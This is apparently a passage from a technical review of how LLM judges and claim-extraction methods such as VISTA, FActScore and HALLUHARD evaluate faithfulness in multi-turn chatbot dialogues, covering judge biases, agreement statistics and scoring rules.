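The direction of a judge's position bias is hard to predict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the first answer, which won on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model leaned the other way. Of the 329 cases the study counted as biased, it chose the second summary in both orders in 273 and the first in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second summary more strongly, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's bias on one task and use the result to correct its scores on another.

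Some judges show little of this bias. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of multi-turn spoken conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the first response by 4.7%. People in the same study leaned very slightly towards the second.

Position bias matters when a judge picks the more faithful of two replies or conversations, but it can't affect a judge that labels a single reply as supported or unsupported. Running the judge on both orders and treating contradictory verdicts as a tie removes most of the bias, but doubles the number of judge calls. Randomising the order, as RankJudge does, stops the bias from favouring one side overall but doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable.

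A judge's accuracy can also depend on where in the conversation a problem occurs. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested how well models that process audio detect unsafe content in spoken dialogues of 3 to 10 turns. The models' sensitivity and specificity varied substantially with which turn contained the unsafe content. A faithfulness judge might likewise miss more errors in some turns than in others, though the study didn't test this.

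Asking a judge for many verdicts in one long session can also bias its scores. According to *AMEL* (2026), earlier exchanges that lean towards one verdict bias later judgments, whether those exchanges come at the start of the session, at the end or throughout. Developers can avoid this by starting a new session for each reply and including only the dialogue history needed to judge it.

### Length and confident wording

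LLM judges often score longer replies higher even when the extra text adds nothing, which may be because longer replies tend to look more thorough. In *MTalk-Bench*, LLM judges favoured longer responses by 17.3% and people favoured them by 12.9%, so only part of the judges' preference departs from human taste.

Even the human preference for longer replies would be a mistake when scoring faithfulness. If the hotel assistant adds an invented refund period to a correct answer, the reply may seem more helpful, but it is now unfaithful. A judge with a length bias might still score it above the short, correct reply. *MTalk-Bench* measured general preference, so the size of this effect on faithfulness scores is unknown. RankJudge can't measure it either, because its flawed turns are about as long as the others.

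Confident wording could have a similar effect. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites one study in which LLM judges marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, although people did not, and another in which LLM judges preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones. A judge with these biases might penalise "I think you'd pay for one night" and accept a made-up claim that is stated confidently.

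RankJudge provides some evidence against this. Its invented answers are written to sound confident, yet they are among the easiest flaws for judges to find, probably because the judges can check the document for support. Without a source, a judge has little besides the reply's tone and plausibility to judge by.

A user who agrees with the assistant might also sway the judge. The review lists a related "bandwagon" effect, in which a judge follows an apparent majority opinion. Suppose the hotel assistant wrongly says that cancelling the day before is free, and the user replies, "Great, that's what I thought." The judge may treat this reply as confirmation, even though it adds no evidence.

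RankJudge comes close to testing whether a user's later agreement with a flawed turn affects the judge. One of its seven user types is misinformed and pushes false claims, and user type made little difference to how hard a pair was to judge. But these users don't necessarily endorse the flawed turn afterwards, so the question remains open. A developer scoring a single reply can remove any later agreement by ending the transcript at that reply, though the user's earlier mistaken beliefs would still be in the history.

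### A model's own text

Zheng and colleagues (2023) described a possible bias in LLM judges towards their own answers, and Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) reported that LLMs recognise and favour text they have written. One plausible explanation is that a model may treat wording it would have chosen itself as a sign of quality. Another is that if a model has learned something false and writes it in a reply, the same model may well accept the claim when it acts as the judge.

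*Hy-MultiTurn* looked for this bias in long conversations and found hardly any. The benchmark contains 209 tasks in Chinese, each a conversation of 12 to 76 turns, and scores the chatbot's final reply. In five of its six types of task, three LLM judges (GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro) decide whether the reply meets each of a list of requirements. The researchers estimated how much extra credit a judge gives to models from its own family, using an approach that in effect treats each score as a sum:

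score = ability of the chatbot + leniency of the judge + extra credit for the same family

The extra credit came to 0.4 percentage points, which isn't statistically significant (p = 0.24).

The design of the test probably helped, because each judge checks one narrow requirement at a time, with notes on borderline cases, so style can have little influence on the verdict. A judge that rates a whole reply from 1 to 5 can more easily favor text like its own. Checking a single claim for faithfulness is more like the *Hy-MultiTurn* task than like rating a whole reply, though shared mistaken beliefs could still bias the result.

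A judge can also score machine-written text unreliably without favoring it. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025), 38 people rated replies in a simulated negotiation with 23 agent turns. Each reply had one version written by a human author and one by a small Llama 3 model. Without example ratings in its prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.632 with people's ratings for the human-written replies, but −0.001 for the machine-written ones, which are the kind a chatbot developer needs a judge to score.

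Adding six example ratings to the prompt raised the figure for machine-written replies to 0.659. The examples came from the same conversation, so the judge might do worse on a new one. The study also looked only at general quality in a single scenario and didn't test whether the judge could check a reply against a source.

Telling an LLM judge who wrote an answer can change its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (Mariorivad, 2025) attached labels such as "human", "expert" or "LLM" to answers in 100 pairs from each of two single-turn collections. Other labels gave the answer's age. The labels swayed both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the models almost never mentioned them in their written explanations, citing the content of the answers instead. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extends the method to six families of labels, including the author's gender.

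Developers can keep names and other irrelevant labels from biasing a judge's scores by leaving them out of the prompt. A judge's explanation may not be the real reason for its verdict, so it is safer to ask for the exact unsupported words and the relevant source passage, because a person can check both.

### Leniency

Two judges can rank chatbots in almost the same order but give them different scores. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, Qwen 3.6 gave an average score of 63.8, compared with 60.1 from DeepSeek-V4 Pro and 59.0 from GPT-5.2. The most and least lenient judges differed by 8.7 points on one chatbot, Claude Opus 4.6. Yet the rank correlation between any two judges' orderings of the 22 chatbot configurations was at least 0.98.

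The gap depended on how much interpretation a task required. The table shows average scores for the five task types that use LLM judges.

| Task for the chatbot | GPT-5.2 | Qwen 3.6 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a detail mentioned much earlier | 41.0 | 48.2 | 44.5 |
| Combine requirements that the user has revised | 67.2 | 68.8 | 62.2 |
| Find the objects that meet several conditions | 75.1 | 77.7 | 75.0 |
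| Hold back an action until a condition is met | 51.1 | 60.8 | 57.7 |
| Work out what a late "it" refers to | 46.5 | 54.2 | 47.8 |

The judges agreed most on which objects a reply had listed and least on whether it had held back properly. Scoring faithfulness involves both kinds of decision. It is clear whether a reply gives the right cancellation deadline, but deciding whether "you should be fine until two days before" is close enough to the policy depends on the judge's standards.

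Leniency does little harm if a developer only wants to know which of two chatbots is more faithful, but it can greatly distort an absolute error rate. If 5% of the hotel chatbot's replies are unfaithful, a judge that passes 4 more replies in every 100 could miss most of them. *Hy-MultiTurn* averages the three judges' scores, which reduces the influence of the most lenient judge but can't show which one has the right standard.

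### Outside knowledge

An LLM judge may rely on general knowledge when the source doesn't address a claim. Suppose the hotel assistant adds that guests must show identification at check-in. Most hotels require this, so a judge may accept the claim even though the policy doesn't mention it. A judge might also reject a faithful reply because it sounds wrong, for example if a hotel had an unusual policy of free cancellation up to a day after the planned arrival.

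None of the studies discussed here measures how often judges make these mistakes in dialogue. At least one strong judge, GPT-5.4, seems able to check answers against the reference without relying on its own knowledge. In the test by Valjakka and colleagues, it flagged true details that the reference lacked, but the test used single-turn answers.

Some judge prompts allow outside knowledge. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of judges' bias towards their own text, uses a prompt that counts a reply as unfaithful if it clearly contradicts the context, or if it goes beyond the context when the task implies that it must not. For other tasks, the reply may draw on the model's own knowledge, even if nobody can verify it. This rule is reasonable for a general-purpose assistant, but the judge has to decide which kind of task it is scoring. A developer who wants strict faithfulness should tell the judge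 to accept only what the source supports, and specify whether the source includes the dialogue history.

### Changes in prompts and repeated runs

The choice of prompt can affect scores more than any of these biases. In the test by Valjakka and colleagues, changing the criterion from faithfulness to factual correctness removed most of GPT-5.4's false alarms. Lu and colleagues found no correlation without example ratings in the prompt and a fairly strong one with them. The four prompts that failed to help Opus 4.7 mainly told it how to do the same task. Prompts may matter most when they change the definition of a good reply or show the judge how people apply it.

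The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same reply, because LLMs usually choose their words partly at random. Lu and colleagues used this variation to distinguish close calls from clear ones, which a single run can't do. They set Gemini 2.0 Flash to be more random than usual and had it compare each pair of replies 50 times, in random order. The share of runs in which it preferred the machine-written reply correlated at 0.656 with the share of people who did.

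Repeating a judgment reduces random variation but not bias. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tested each question for an effect of order and found a significant one on 24 of 29. This was true even of GPT-4.1-mini, which showed no significant lean over the whole set. Running such a judge many times in the same order would only make a biased result look more certain.

*Hy-MultiTurn* also repeats each task three times, but the chatbot writes a new reply each time. The variation in scores therefore comes partly from the replies and doesn't show how consistently a judge scores the same reply. A developer can measure that consistency by having the judge score the same few hundred replies twice.

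### Why agreement between judges is not accuracy

The three *Hy-MultiTurn* judges agreed closely, with any two giving the same verdict 94.1% of the time across 77,481 decisions. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters and corrects for chance, was 0.835. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 64% agreement.

Kappa measures agreement among the judges, not their accuracy. Suppose 100 replies are unfaithful and three judges all miss the same 20 because the false claims sound plausible. The judges agree perfectly on these replies, but each has a sensitivity of only 80%. This could easily happen with LLMs, which learn from much of the same text and may share factual errors and biases toward certain kinds of writing.

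Shared errors also limit what a developer can gain by adding judges. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right 89.6% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, the vote would be right only 80% of the time. *CARE* (2026), which proposes a way to combine judges, warns that combining many judges can compound their biases in ways that correcting each judge separately doesn't address.

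A judge that is consistent with itself isn't necessarily accurate. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest rate of inconsistent choices in the test on summaries but came second to last in RankJudge. The two results are compatible because the tasks are different.

RankJudge itself relies partly on agreement among judges. Tang and colleagues drop pairs on which every judge fails, because these pairs don't affect the ranking and are likely to have wrong labels. That assumption about the labels is often fair, but if all 21 judges shared a blind spot, dropping these pairs would remove the evidence of it. Only people who check the replies without seeing the judges' verdicts can tell a shared blind spot from a wrong label.

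### Giving the judge the full source

A judge can also fail because it doesn't have enough of the source. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) had to solve this problem in *HALLUHARD* because the chatbots they test choose their own sources. The benchmark starts from 950 questions about law, research, medicine and programming. Another LLM plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the chatbot must cite a source for every factual claim. A claim fails if the cited source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim.

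The second kind of failure is easy to miss. In one example, a chatbot gives a correct reference for a paper about SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but says the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers must not change over time. A judge that checked only the title and authors would accept the claim.

Except in programming, where the judge assesses the whole reply, the checking has four steps.

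1. An LLM extracts claims from the conversation, each with its citation.
2. A second component searches the web, in up to five rounds, until it has enough evidence. It can download full web pages and PDF files.
3. The software divides the text into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words.
4. The judge, GPT-5-mini, decides whether the reference is correct and whether the text supports the claim. If it can't decide, an LLM with its own web search takes over.

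SAFE, an older method, checks claims against the short snippets on a search results page. In one case, a chatbot cited a long physics review for a claim about rare particle decays. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets described the review only in general terms. The new judge had the full text and found the relevant discussion.

To check the judge, two postgraduates spent about ten hours verifying more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. The table shows how often each method matched the labels the postgraduates settled on.

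| Comparison | Reference is correct | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard judge with people | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with people | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with people | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The judge comes fairly close to human agreement on whether a source supports a claim. It beat the OpenAI model by about four claims, which could easily be luck, but it cost about a third as much. Its lead over SAFE is larger, and lack of context explained half of the cases where SAFE was wrong and the new judge was right.

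These percentages aren't corrected for chance, and unsupported claims are very common in this benchmark. GPT-5.2, with reasoning but without web search, failed the support check on 73.8% of its research claims. If the ten replies had a similar failure rate, a judge that rejected every claim would have agreed with people about three-quarters of the time.

In a second check, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions on legal claims and agreed with 94% of those about references and 86% of those about support. The reviewer could see each decision before assessing it, which may have encouraged agreement.

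Most of the remaining disagreements were about strictness. The judge rejected one reference because the page range ended at 644 instead of 645. It rejected a summary of a psychology book because the book didn't contain the sample questions that the chatbot had suggested for teachers, though the human annotators accepted them as an application of the book's ideas. It was too lenient on a legal case, accepting a general rule about puns in trademarks that went beyond the ruling. The two postgraduates disagreed with each other about similar cases, so a better judge wouldn't resolve these disagreements without a clearer definition of support.

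Fan and colleagues assessed the judge on separate claims, so their figures don't show how well it would follow a long conversation. The hotel's developer has an easier task in one respect, because the chatbot's source is already known and the policy fits into any prompt. With a longer document, the developer should give the judge the full relevant sections, not just the snippet the chatbot's search returned. Otherwise the judge may reject a faithful reply whose support is in the next paragraph.

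## Does it help to split turns into claims and track earlier statements?

Fan and colleagues' judge checks one claim at a time, while most of the other judges covered so far gave a single verdict on a whole reply or conversation. Splitting a turn into claims shows which part of a reply is wrong, which a single verdict can't do. It also lets a developer store the claims and check later turns against them. In the main test of this approach, splitting usually made LLMs more accurate on single turns. Storing claims added nothing there, and the strongest model found self-contradictions at least as well by reading the whole conversation.

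### Scoring a text by its claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had people check chatbots' biographies of real people against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 facts each, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. A yes or no for each sentence would therefore have hidden a lot. Instead, the researchers split each biography into short statements with one piece of information each and scored it as

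score = supported statements / all statements

ChatGPT averaged 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, averaged 71.5%. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built a version that uses language models to do the splitting and checking. Its estimates were off by less than 2%.

*Ragas* (2023) applies the same formula to answers based on a retrieved passage. An LLM turns each sentence of the answer into one or more statements, using the question for context, then judges whether the passage supports each statement. Katsis and colleagues used this RAGAS faithfulness score on MTRAG.

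The formula assumes that support is never debatable, that every statement matters equally and that the source doesn't conflict with itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps these assumptions. The annotators in Fan and colleagues' study disagreed about support often enough to show that the first assumption is only roughly true. A chatbot can also score well by saying little, since the formula measures how much of the reply is supported but not how much the reply leaves out.

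FActScore can also lose context in a conversation because it splits the text into sentences before extracting statements. The hotel reply "No, sorry, you'd pay for one night then" could become a claim with no date.

### How VISTA checks a turn

VISTA, a method from Lewis and colleagues, adapts claim checking to conversations in which each assistant turn has its own source passage. An LLM performs the first three steps below, using a separate prompt for each.

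1. **Extraction.** The LLM receives the dialogue history and the current turn, and lists the turn's claims as complete statements. It also lists what the speaker takes for granted. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields one claim about embroidery and one about the speaker.
2. **Verification.** For each claim, the LLM receives the source passage and the store of earlier claims, but not the dialogue history. It labels the claim verified or unverifiable.
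3. **Categorisation.** The LLM sorts each unverifiable claim into one of four types: contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope (mainly opinions and personal experiences) or abstention (such as "I don't know").
4. **Update.** The software adds verified and out-of-scope claims to the store and discards the rest.

In the hotel conversation, the store already contains "Cancelling is free up to 48 hours before arrival" from the assistant's first reply. The last reply might then produce these results.

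| Extracted claim | Result | Added to the store? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the day before arrival is not free | Verified from the policy | Yes |
| Cancelling the day before arrival costs one night | Verified from the policy | Yes |
| The assistant is sorry | Unverifiable: out of scope | Yes |

If the assistant had invented a refund period, that claim would lack evidence. If it had told the user that cancelling the day before is free, the policy would contradict that claim, and neither claim would be added to the store.

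When Lewis and colleagues test VISTA, they count a turn as unfaithful if it contains an unverifiable claim of any of the four types, because existing benchmarks mostly don't distinguish them. Under that rule, the hotel's correct reply would fail if the LLM listed the word "sorry" as a claim. The four types let a developer who wants to measure faithfulness count only contradicted claims and those lacking evidence.

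The store also avoids one of the problems with corrections. The hotel assistant's false claim that cancelling is always free contradicts the policy, so it never enters the store and can't cause a false alarm when the assistant later withdraws it and gives the right answer. For the same reason, VISTA can't detect a self-contradiction if the earlier statement was the false one.

Two weaknesses follow from the design. Because the verification prompt leaves out the history, the user's words don't count as evidence. If a guest mentions two rooms and the assistant repeats this, the LLM will probably label the claim as lacking evidence. The store can also make an unsupported statement look supported. If the assistant claims to have stayed at the hotel, the LLM should label this out of scope, and the claim enters the store. If the assistant repeats the claim, the LLM may label it verified because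 the store now contains it.

### Accuracy on single turns

Lewis and colleagues tested VISTA on samples from BEGIN, FaithDial, AIS and FADE. Earlier comparisons also used the first two. AIS contains replies that annotators labelled with the "According to P, s" test of Rashkin and colleagues. FADE comes from *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems* (2023). Many of its errors are artificial, but the sample contains real GPT-2 replies with human-verified labels. The source for these replies is a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. In all four datasets, each label applies to a single turn.

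The researchers ran VISTA, FActScore and a plain judge with each of eight LLMs. The plain judge received the passage, the conversation and the reply, and gave one verdict with a short explanation. The researchers changed FActScore to extract claims from whole turns instead of single sentences, which made it more accurate. The table shows the percentage of turns classified correctly with two of the LLMs.

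| Dataset | Turns | GPT-5: VISTA | GPT-5: FActScore | GPT-5: plain judge | Llama-70B: VISTA | Llama-70B: FActScore | Llama-70B: plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | 500 | 60.20 | 59.20 | 57.40 | 62.40 | 56.00 | 55.80 |
| BEGIN | 500 | 87.20 | 71.00 | 70.00 | 77.40 | 53.00 | 79.00 |
| FaithDial | 2,229 | 79.54 | 67.03 | 64.65 | 72.36 | 54.60 | 72.90 |
| FADE | 639 | 63.38 | 59.87 | 59.47 | 65.10 | 56.65 | 62.28 |

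VISTA beat FActScore with every LLM on every dataset, and it beat the plain judge in 30 of 32 comparisons. In the other two, Llama-70B on BEGIN and on FaithDial, the judge was slightly but not significantly ahead. On AIS and FADE, no LLM got more than about 66% of turns right with any method. Some of these errors may be due to incorrect benchmark labels, since Lewis and colleagues' annotators disagreed with many of the original labels.

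The GPT-5 results need some caution because the accuracies don't match the counts in the paper's appendix of turns that only one of two methods got right. On FaithDial, VISTA alone was right on 549 turns and the plain judge alone on 404, which implies a lead of 6.5 points for VISTA rather than the 14.9 points given by the accuracies. On AIS, the counts would put the judge ahead. For the other seven LLMs, the FaithDial counts match VISTA's reported lead over the judge to within a point.

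The comparison also favours VISTA in two ways. All three of its prompts include worked examples, while the plain judge's prompt has none. The plain judge is also prompted to flag unsupported factual claims, but FaithDial labels invented personal experiences as unfaithful too, and VISTA's scoring rule flags those automatically. So part of VISTA's lead on FaithDial may come from matching the dataset's definition more closely rather than from checking facts better.

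An LLM can still accept unsupported claims after a turn is split into individual claims. Lewis and colleagues had three people label 888 claims from 227 turns. GPT-5 chose the right category for 81.5% of the claims, but it accepted 41 of the 213 that lacked evidence. Llama-70B accepted 102 of those 213, almost half.

### Which parts of VISTA matter

To find out where the gains came from, Lewis and colleagues removed parts of VISTA one at a time, using DeepSeek-V3 on FaithDial.

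| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 81.70% |
| No stored claims during verification | 81.74% |
| No dialogue history during extraction | 77.24% |
| No worked examples | 70.17% |

The examples make the largest difference, 11.5 points. They can't explain VISTA's whole lead, because even without them it scored well above the plain judge, which got 55.45% with the same LLM. But the study didn't test a plain judge with examples, which would be the fairer comparison and might reduce the gap considerably.

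Removing the history from extraction lowered performance by 4.5 points. One would expect this drop if many turns contain words like "then" or "it", which the LLM can't replace without knowing what came before.

Removing VISTA's stored claims made no difference on FaithDial, but the dataset is a poor test of them because its labels depend only on the passage for the current turn. In one conversation, the assistant mentions that people called Elvis Presley the king of rock and roll. It later compares Elvis to Michael Jackson, and the passage for that turn covers only Jackson. VISTA needs the stored claims to verify the claim about Elvis, but that claim is unfaithful under FaithDial's definition, so accepting it earns no credit.

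### Contradictions between turns

The store should be more useful for finding self-contradictions. Lewis and colleagues tested this on 500 conversations, half of which end with a contradiction, from a dataset they call RGM-Contradictions. Sato, Akama and colleagues built the dataset by collecting follow-up questions from casual conversations and having eight chatbots answer them (*A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, 2024). In one example, a speaker who has hurt a toe doing ballet is asked how often they practise, and a chatbot answering as that speaker says, "I don't do ballet myself".

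The table shows F1 for detecting contradictions. The ordinary version of VISTA judges each claim using only the store, since these conversations have no source passages. Another version adds the full dialogue history to the verification and categorisation prompts.

| LLM | Ordinary VISTA | VISTA with history | With history but no store | Plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 89.1 |
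| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 76.2 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 19.1 | 67.0 |

GPT-5 caught 15.2% of the contradictions without the conversation history and 86.4% with it. Lewis and colleagues explain why with two claims about the assistant's brother, one that he lives out of town and one that he lives in the city. Read alone, the claims could be about different brothers, but the conversation makes it clear that the speaker means the same one. Extraction is supposed to make each claim understandable by itself, yet here it discards the information that both claims are about the same person.

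The prompt may also have lowered GPT-5's score. It defines a contradicted claim as one that conflicts with the reference text, but this test had no reference text, so an LLM that followed the definition literally would rarely use that label.

Once the history is available, the store adds little for GPT-5 but a lot for weaker LLMs. It raises DeepSeek-V3's F1 by 22.7 points, probably because a short list of earlier claims makes the relevant one easier to find. As a plain judge, GPT-5 beat VISTA with history by only 17 of the 500 conversations. Llama 3.1 8B's score as a plain judge is misleading because it flagged almost everything, and flagging every conversation would give an F1 of 66.7.

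These results provide little evidence about long conversations, because about 77% of the contradictory replies that Sato and colleagues collected conflict with the same speaker's previous turn. The labels are also uncertain, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.41 and 0.47 among the three annotators. In one ambiguous case, a speaker has had a promising interview, and a chatbot continues by saying that it went well because "they called me back to set up an interview". The reply is a contradiction unless it means a second interview.

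### Could an entailment checker verify the claims?

Extracting claims removes several features of dialogue that make entailment checkers fail. It separates facts from small talk and replaces pronouns with names, so each claim resembles the hypotheses in NLI training data. An entailment checker might therefore be able to replace the LLM in VISTA's verification step and use less compute. Lewis and colleagues didn't test this, but research on splitting ordinary NLI hypotheses gives some idea of what would happen.

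*Atomic-SNLI* (Huang, 2026) split the hypotheses in SNLI's test set into single facts and ran four small checkers on each fact. A premise counted as entailing a hypothesis only if it entailed every fact, and as contradicting it if it contradicted any fact. Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 0.8 points for all four checkers, with the best one going from 92.38% to 91.65%.

The problem is probably larger than that small drop suggests, because 89% of the hypotheses contained only one fact. If the whole drop came from the 1,057 hypotheses with more than one fact, accuracy on those fell by about six or seven points. The strict rule makes this likely, since one wrong decision can change the result for the whole sentence. If a checker accepted 95% of supported claims and its errors were independent, it would pass a fully supported turn with four claims only 81% of the time.

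Training on single facts helps. A very small checker that Huang trained this way got 86.6% of 149 three-fact hypotheses right, compared with 76.5% for the same network trained on ordinary SNLI, though this is a small sample. For this test, Huang replaced the strict rule with one that adds up each label's probabilities across the facts and picks the label with the highest total. This tolerates occasional mistakes by the checker, but it is a bad rule for faithfulness because two well-supported claims can outweigh an invented third, as they can with SummaC's average.

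LLMs have a similar problem with single facts. *NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) compared six LLMs' direct labels for 1,000 SNLI examples with labels derived from their decisions on each extracted fact. The derived labels were less accurate for all six. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 81.9%, and Llama 3 70B's from 87.7% to 84.8%. Some of the extracted facts were awkward, such as "The thing being swept is up", which may have made them harder to judge than the original sentence.

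Llama 3 70B's decisions on the separate facts were consistent with its label for the whole example 89.5% of the time when that label was correct, but only 46.3% of the time when it was wrong. A developer could use such disagreements to choose replies for a person to review.

Both studies used short hypotheses about image captions, which have no small talk and no pronouns that refer to earlier turns. They show that splitting has a drawback, but not whether its benefits in dialogue would outweigh that drawback for an entailment checker.

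### Mistakes that carry forward

Every later step depends on the extracted claims. If the LLM took "then" in the hotel reply to mean 48 hours before arrival, verification would test a claim that the assistant never made. If the LLM left out an invented refund period, no later step could find it. A wrongly verified claim can also enter the store and support the same mistake in later turns. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that errors can spread this way but don't measure how often they do.

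A test of abstentions, using 500 single-turn requests and DeepSeek-V3, gives some figures on missing claims. VISTA classified 90.6% correctly and missed 19 of the 250 abstentions. In seven of those 19, the LLM hadn't listed the refusal as a claim. For example, a chatbot declined to reveal users' passwords and explained that sharing them violates privacy. The LLM listed several claims about privacy but not the refusal.

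The extra steps take time, too. Checking every assistant turn in one FaithDial conversation took between 10 seconds and 3 minutes, depending on the LLM.

### Tracking statements in a graph

VISTA's store is a plain list, while *SKG-Eval* organises the assistant's statements by subject. An LLM turns each statement into a subject, a relation and an object, such as (breakfast, costs, €15). The software also records the turn number, whether the statement is a fact, advice or a hypothetical, and whether several values could be true at once. *SKG-Eval* merges subjects with very similar names.

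The software then compares each new statement with earlier ones about the same subject. It uses fixed tests rather than an LLM to detect negation, opposite verbs such as "increases" and "decreases", different numbers and incompatible objects. If the assistant later gives the price of breakfast as €20, the number test should report a contradiction with a confidence of 0.92. The turn's logic score is 1 minus the highest confidence, or 0.08 here. Any turn with a logic score below 0.60 gets at most 0.40 overall, however relevant it is. The report includes both statements, so a person can check the conflict.

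If the user asks to change something, the method leaves the old statement out of the comparison. But it looks for such requests only in the user's message, so it may still flag an assistant that corrects its own mistake. The exception also lasts only one turn, so if the assistant repeats the new information later, the method may compare it with the old statement again.

The software compares statements in the graph in pairs, so it can miss conflicts that involve three or more statements. For example, no test multiplies a nightly price by the number of nights to check a total.

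On MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations, the method's scores for whole conversations had a rank correlation of 0.74 with human ratings of quality. GPT-4o, used as a judge with the full history, reached 0.61. When the researchers replaced the contradiction tests with an entailment checker, the method's correlation fell to 0.65. This suggests that an entailment checker tracks statements less well, but the ratings cover general quality, and the method doesn't check replies against a source.

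In a separate test of contradictions, it averaged an F1 of 79.8, against 60.4 for GPT-4o with the history. That test used only six conversations, which the researchers had designed around the kinds of conflict their software looks for. In their error analysis, the most common practical failures came from extraction, which was also the weak spot in VISTA. For example, the LLM split some statements badly and failed to match the names of some subjects.

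*Temporal Graph Network* (Rathore, Aneesh and Singh, 2026) also uses a graph. It links whole turns that are adjacent or mention the same people or things, then trains a classifier on the resulting graph. The method improved only slightly on existing ones.

### From claims to a conversation score

After labeling each claim, an evaluator still has to combine the labels into a score for each turn and then for the conversation. Lewis and colleagues mention a final VISTA score but give no formula for it. The simplest method is to average each turn's share of supported claims, but this can hide a serious error.

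Suppose two hotel conversations each have five assistant turns with two claims per turn. In conversation A, the assistant makes one mistake, telling a guest that cancelling the day before arrival is free. In conversation B, it twice adds that the lobby has free coffee, which is true but isn't in the source.

| Conversation | Share of supported claims in each turn | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
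| A: wrong cancellation terms | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| B: unsupported remark about coffee, twice | 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.80 | 0.5 |

With a threshold of 0.8, both conversations pass on their mean scores, and A's mean is higher than B's. The lowest score reveals the problem in A, but by that measure the remark about coffee is equally bad. To tell them apart, a developer has to give some claims more weight or report contradicted claims separately from those that lack evidence. *Hy-MultiTurn* similarly weights its requirements by importance and also reports how often a reply meets all of them.

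Some evidence suggests that people judge conversations by their worst turn. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MT-Bench-101*, had GPT-4 score each turn from 1 to 10 and took the lowest as the score for the conversation. On 100 conversations, GPT-4 agreed with five human experts 87% of the time, compared with 75% when they used the average score instead. However, the experts rated general quality rather than faithfulness, and the benchmark's conversations average only about three turns. Longer conversations give the judge more chances to score a turn too low by mistake, and one such mistake can lower the score for the whole conversation.

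*SKG-Eval* gives later turns more weight and adjusts the score for whether the conversation is improving or getting worse. This is a strange rule for faithfulness, because a guest who gets the wrong cancellation terms early may still act on them. Suppose one of five turns scores 0.40 because of a contradiction and the others score 1. The paper's formula gives the conversation 0.97 if the bad turn is the second and 0.69 if it is the last.

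The choice of scoring rule can also change which chatbot looks best. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to people in crisis, normally scores only the final turn. When its researchers gave credit for good content anywhere in the conversation, some models gained more than others. They also tried to measure quality turn by turn but gave up because clinicians' labels for individual turns had a kappa of about 0.03, compared with 0.64 for the final turns of the same conversations. Taking the average or minimum of turn scores is only useful if those scores are reliable.

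If the hotel assistant gives the wrong terms once and then bases three more answers on them, a simple count gives four errors, although fixing the first might prevent the rest. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) prompts the judge to find the earliest faulty turn and mark errors that result from it as propagation. A developer can then count separate mistakes and still see how many replies each one affected.

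## How can the two metrics be combined?

A developer doesn't have to choose between an entailment checker and an LLM judge. The table shows four ways to use them together.

| Design | How it works | When it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | Both metrics score every turn, and a formula merges the scores | The developer can afford both metrics and has human labels for setting the weights |
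| Cascade | The checker decides the clear cases, and the judge decides the rest | The judge is too slow or expensive to run on every turn |
| Division of labour | An LLM rewrites the turn as complete claims, and a smaller model checks each one against the source | Replies contain small talk, pronouns or missing words |
| Review of disagreements | People check the turns on which the metrics disagree | Reviewers have little time |

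Combining the two verdicts can improve accuracy only where the metrics make different mistakes. If both pass the same unfaithful reply, the combined metric will pass it too. Some of their mistakes probably differ, because small talk often misleads entailment checkers but shouldn't mislead an LLM judge, while a judge may rely on general knowledge to accept a claim that the source doesn't support.

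Two metrics with the same overall accuracy can make opposite mistakes. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges alongside decision models, which follow written instructions as a judge does but return only a probability for each permitted answer. On 2,675 single replies from RAGTruth, a set of LLM outputs that people checked against their sources, Perplexity's Decider and GPT-6 Sol both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. The Decider caught 68.5% of the unfaithful replies and passed 96.8% of the faithful ones, while GPT-6 Sol caught 94.1% and passed only 71.2%.

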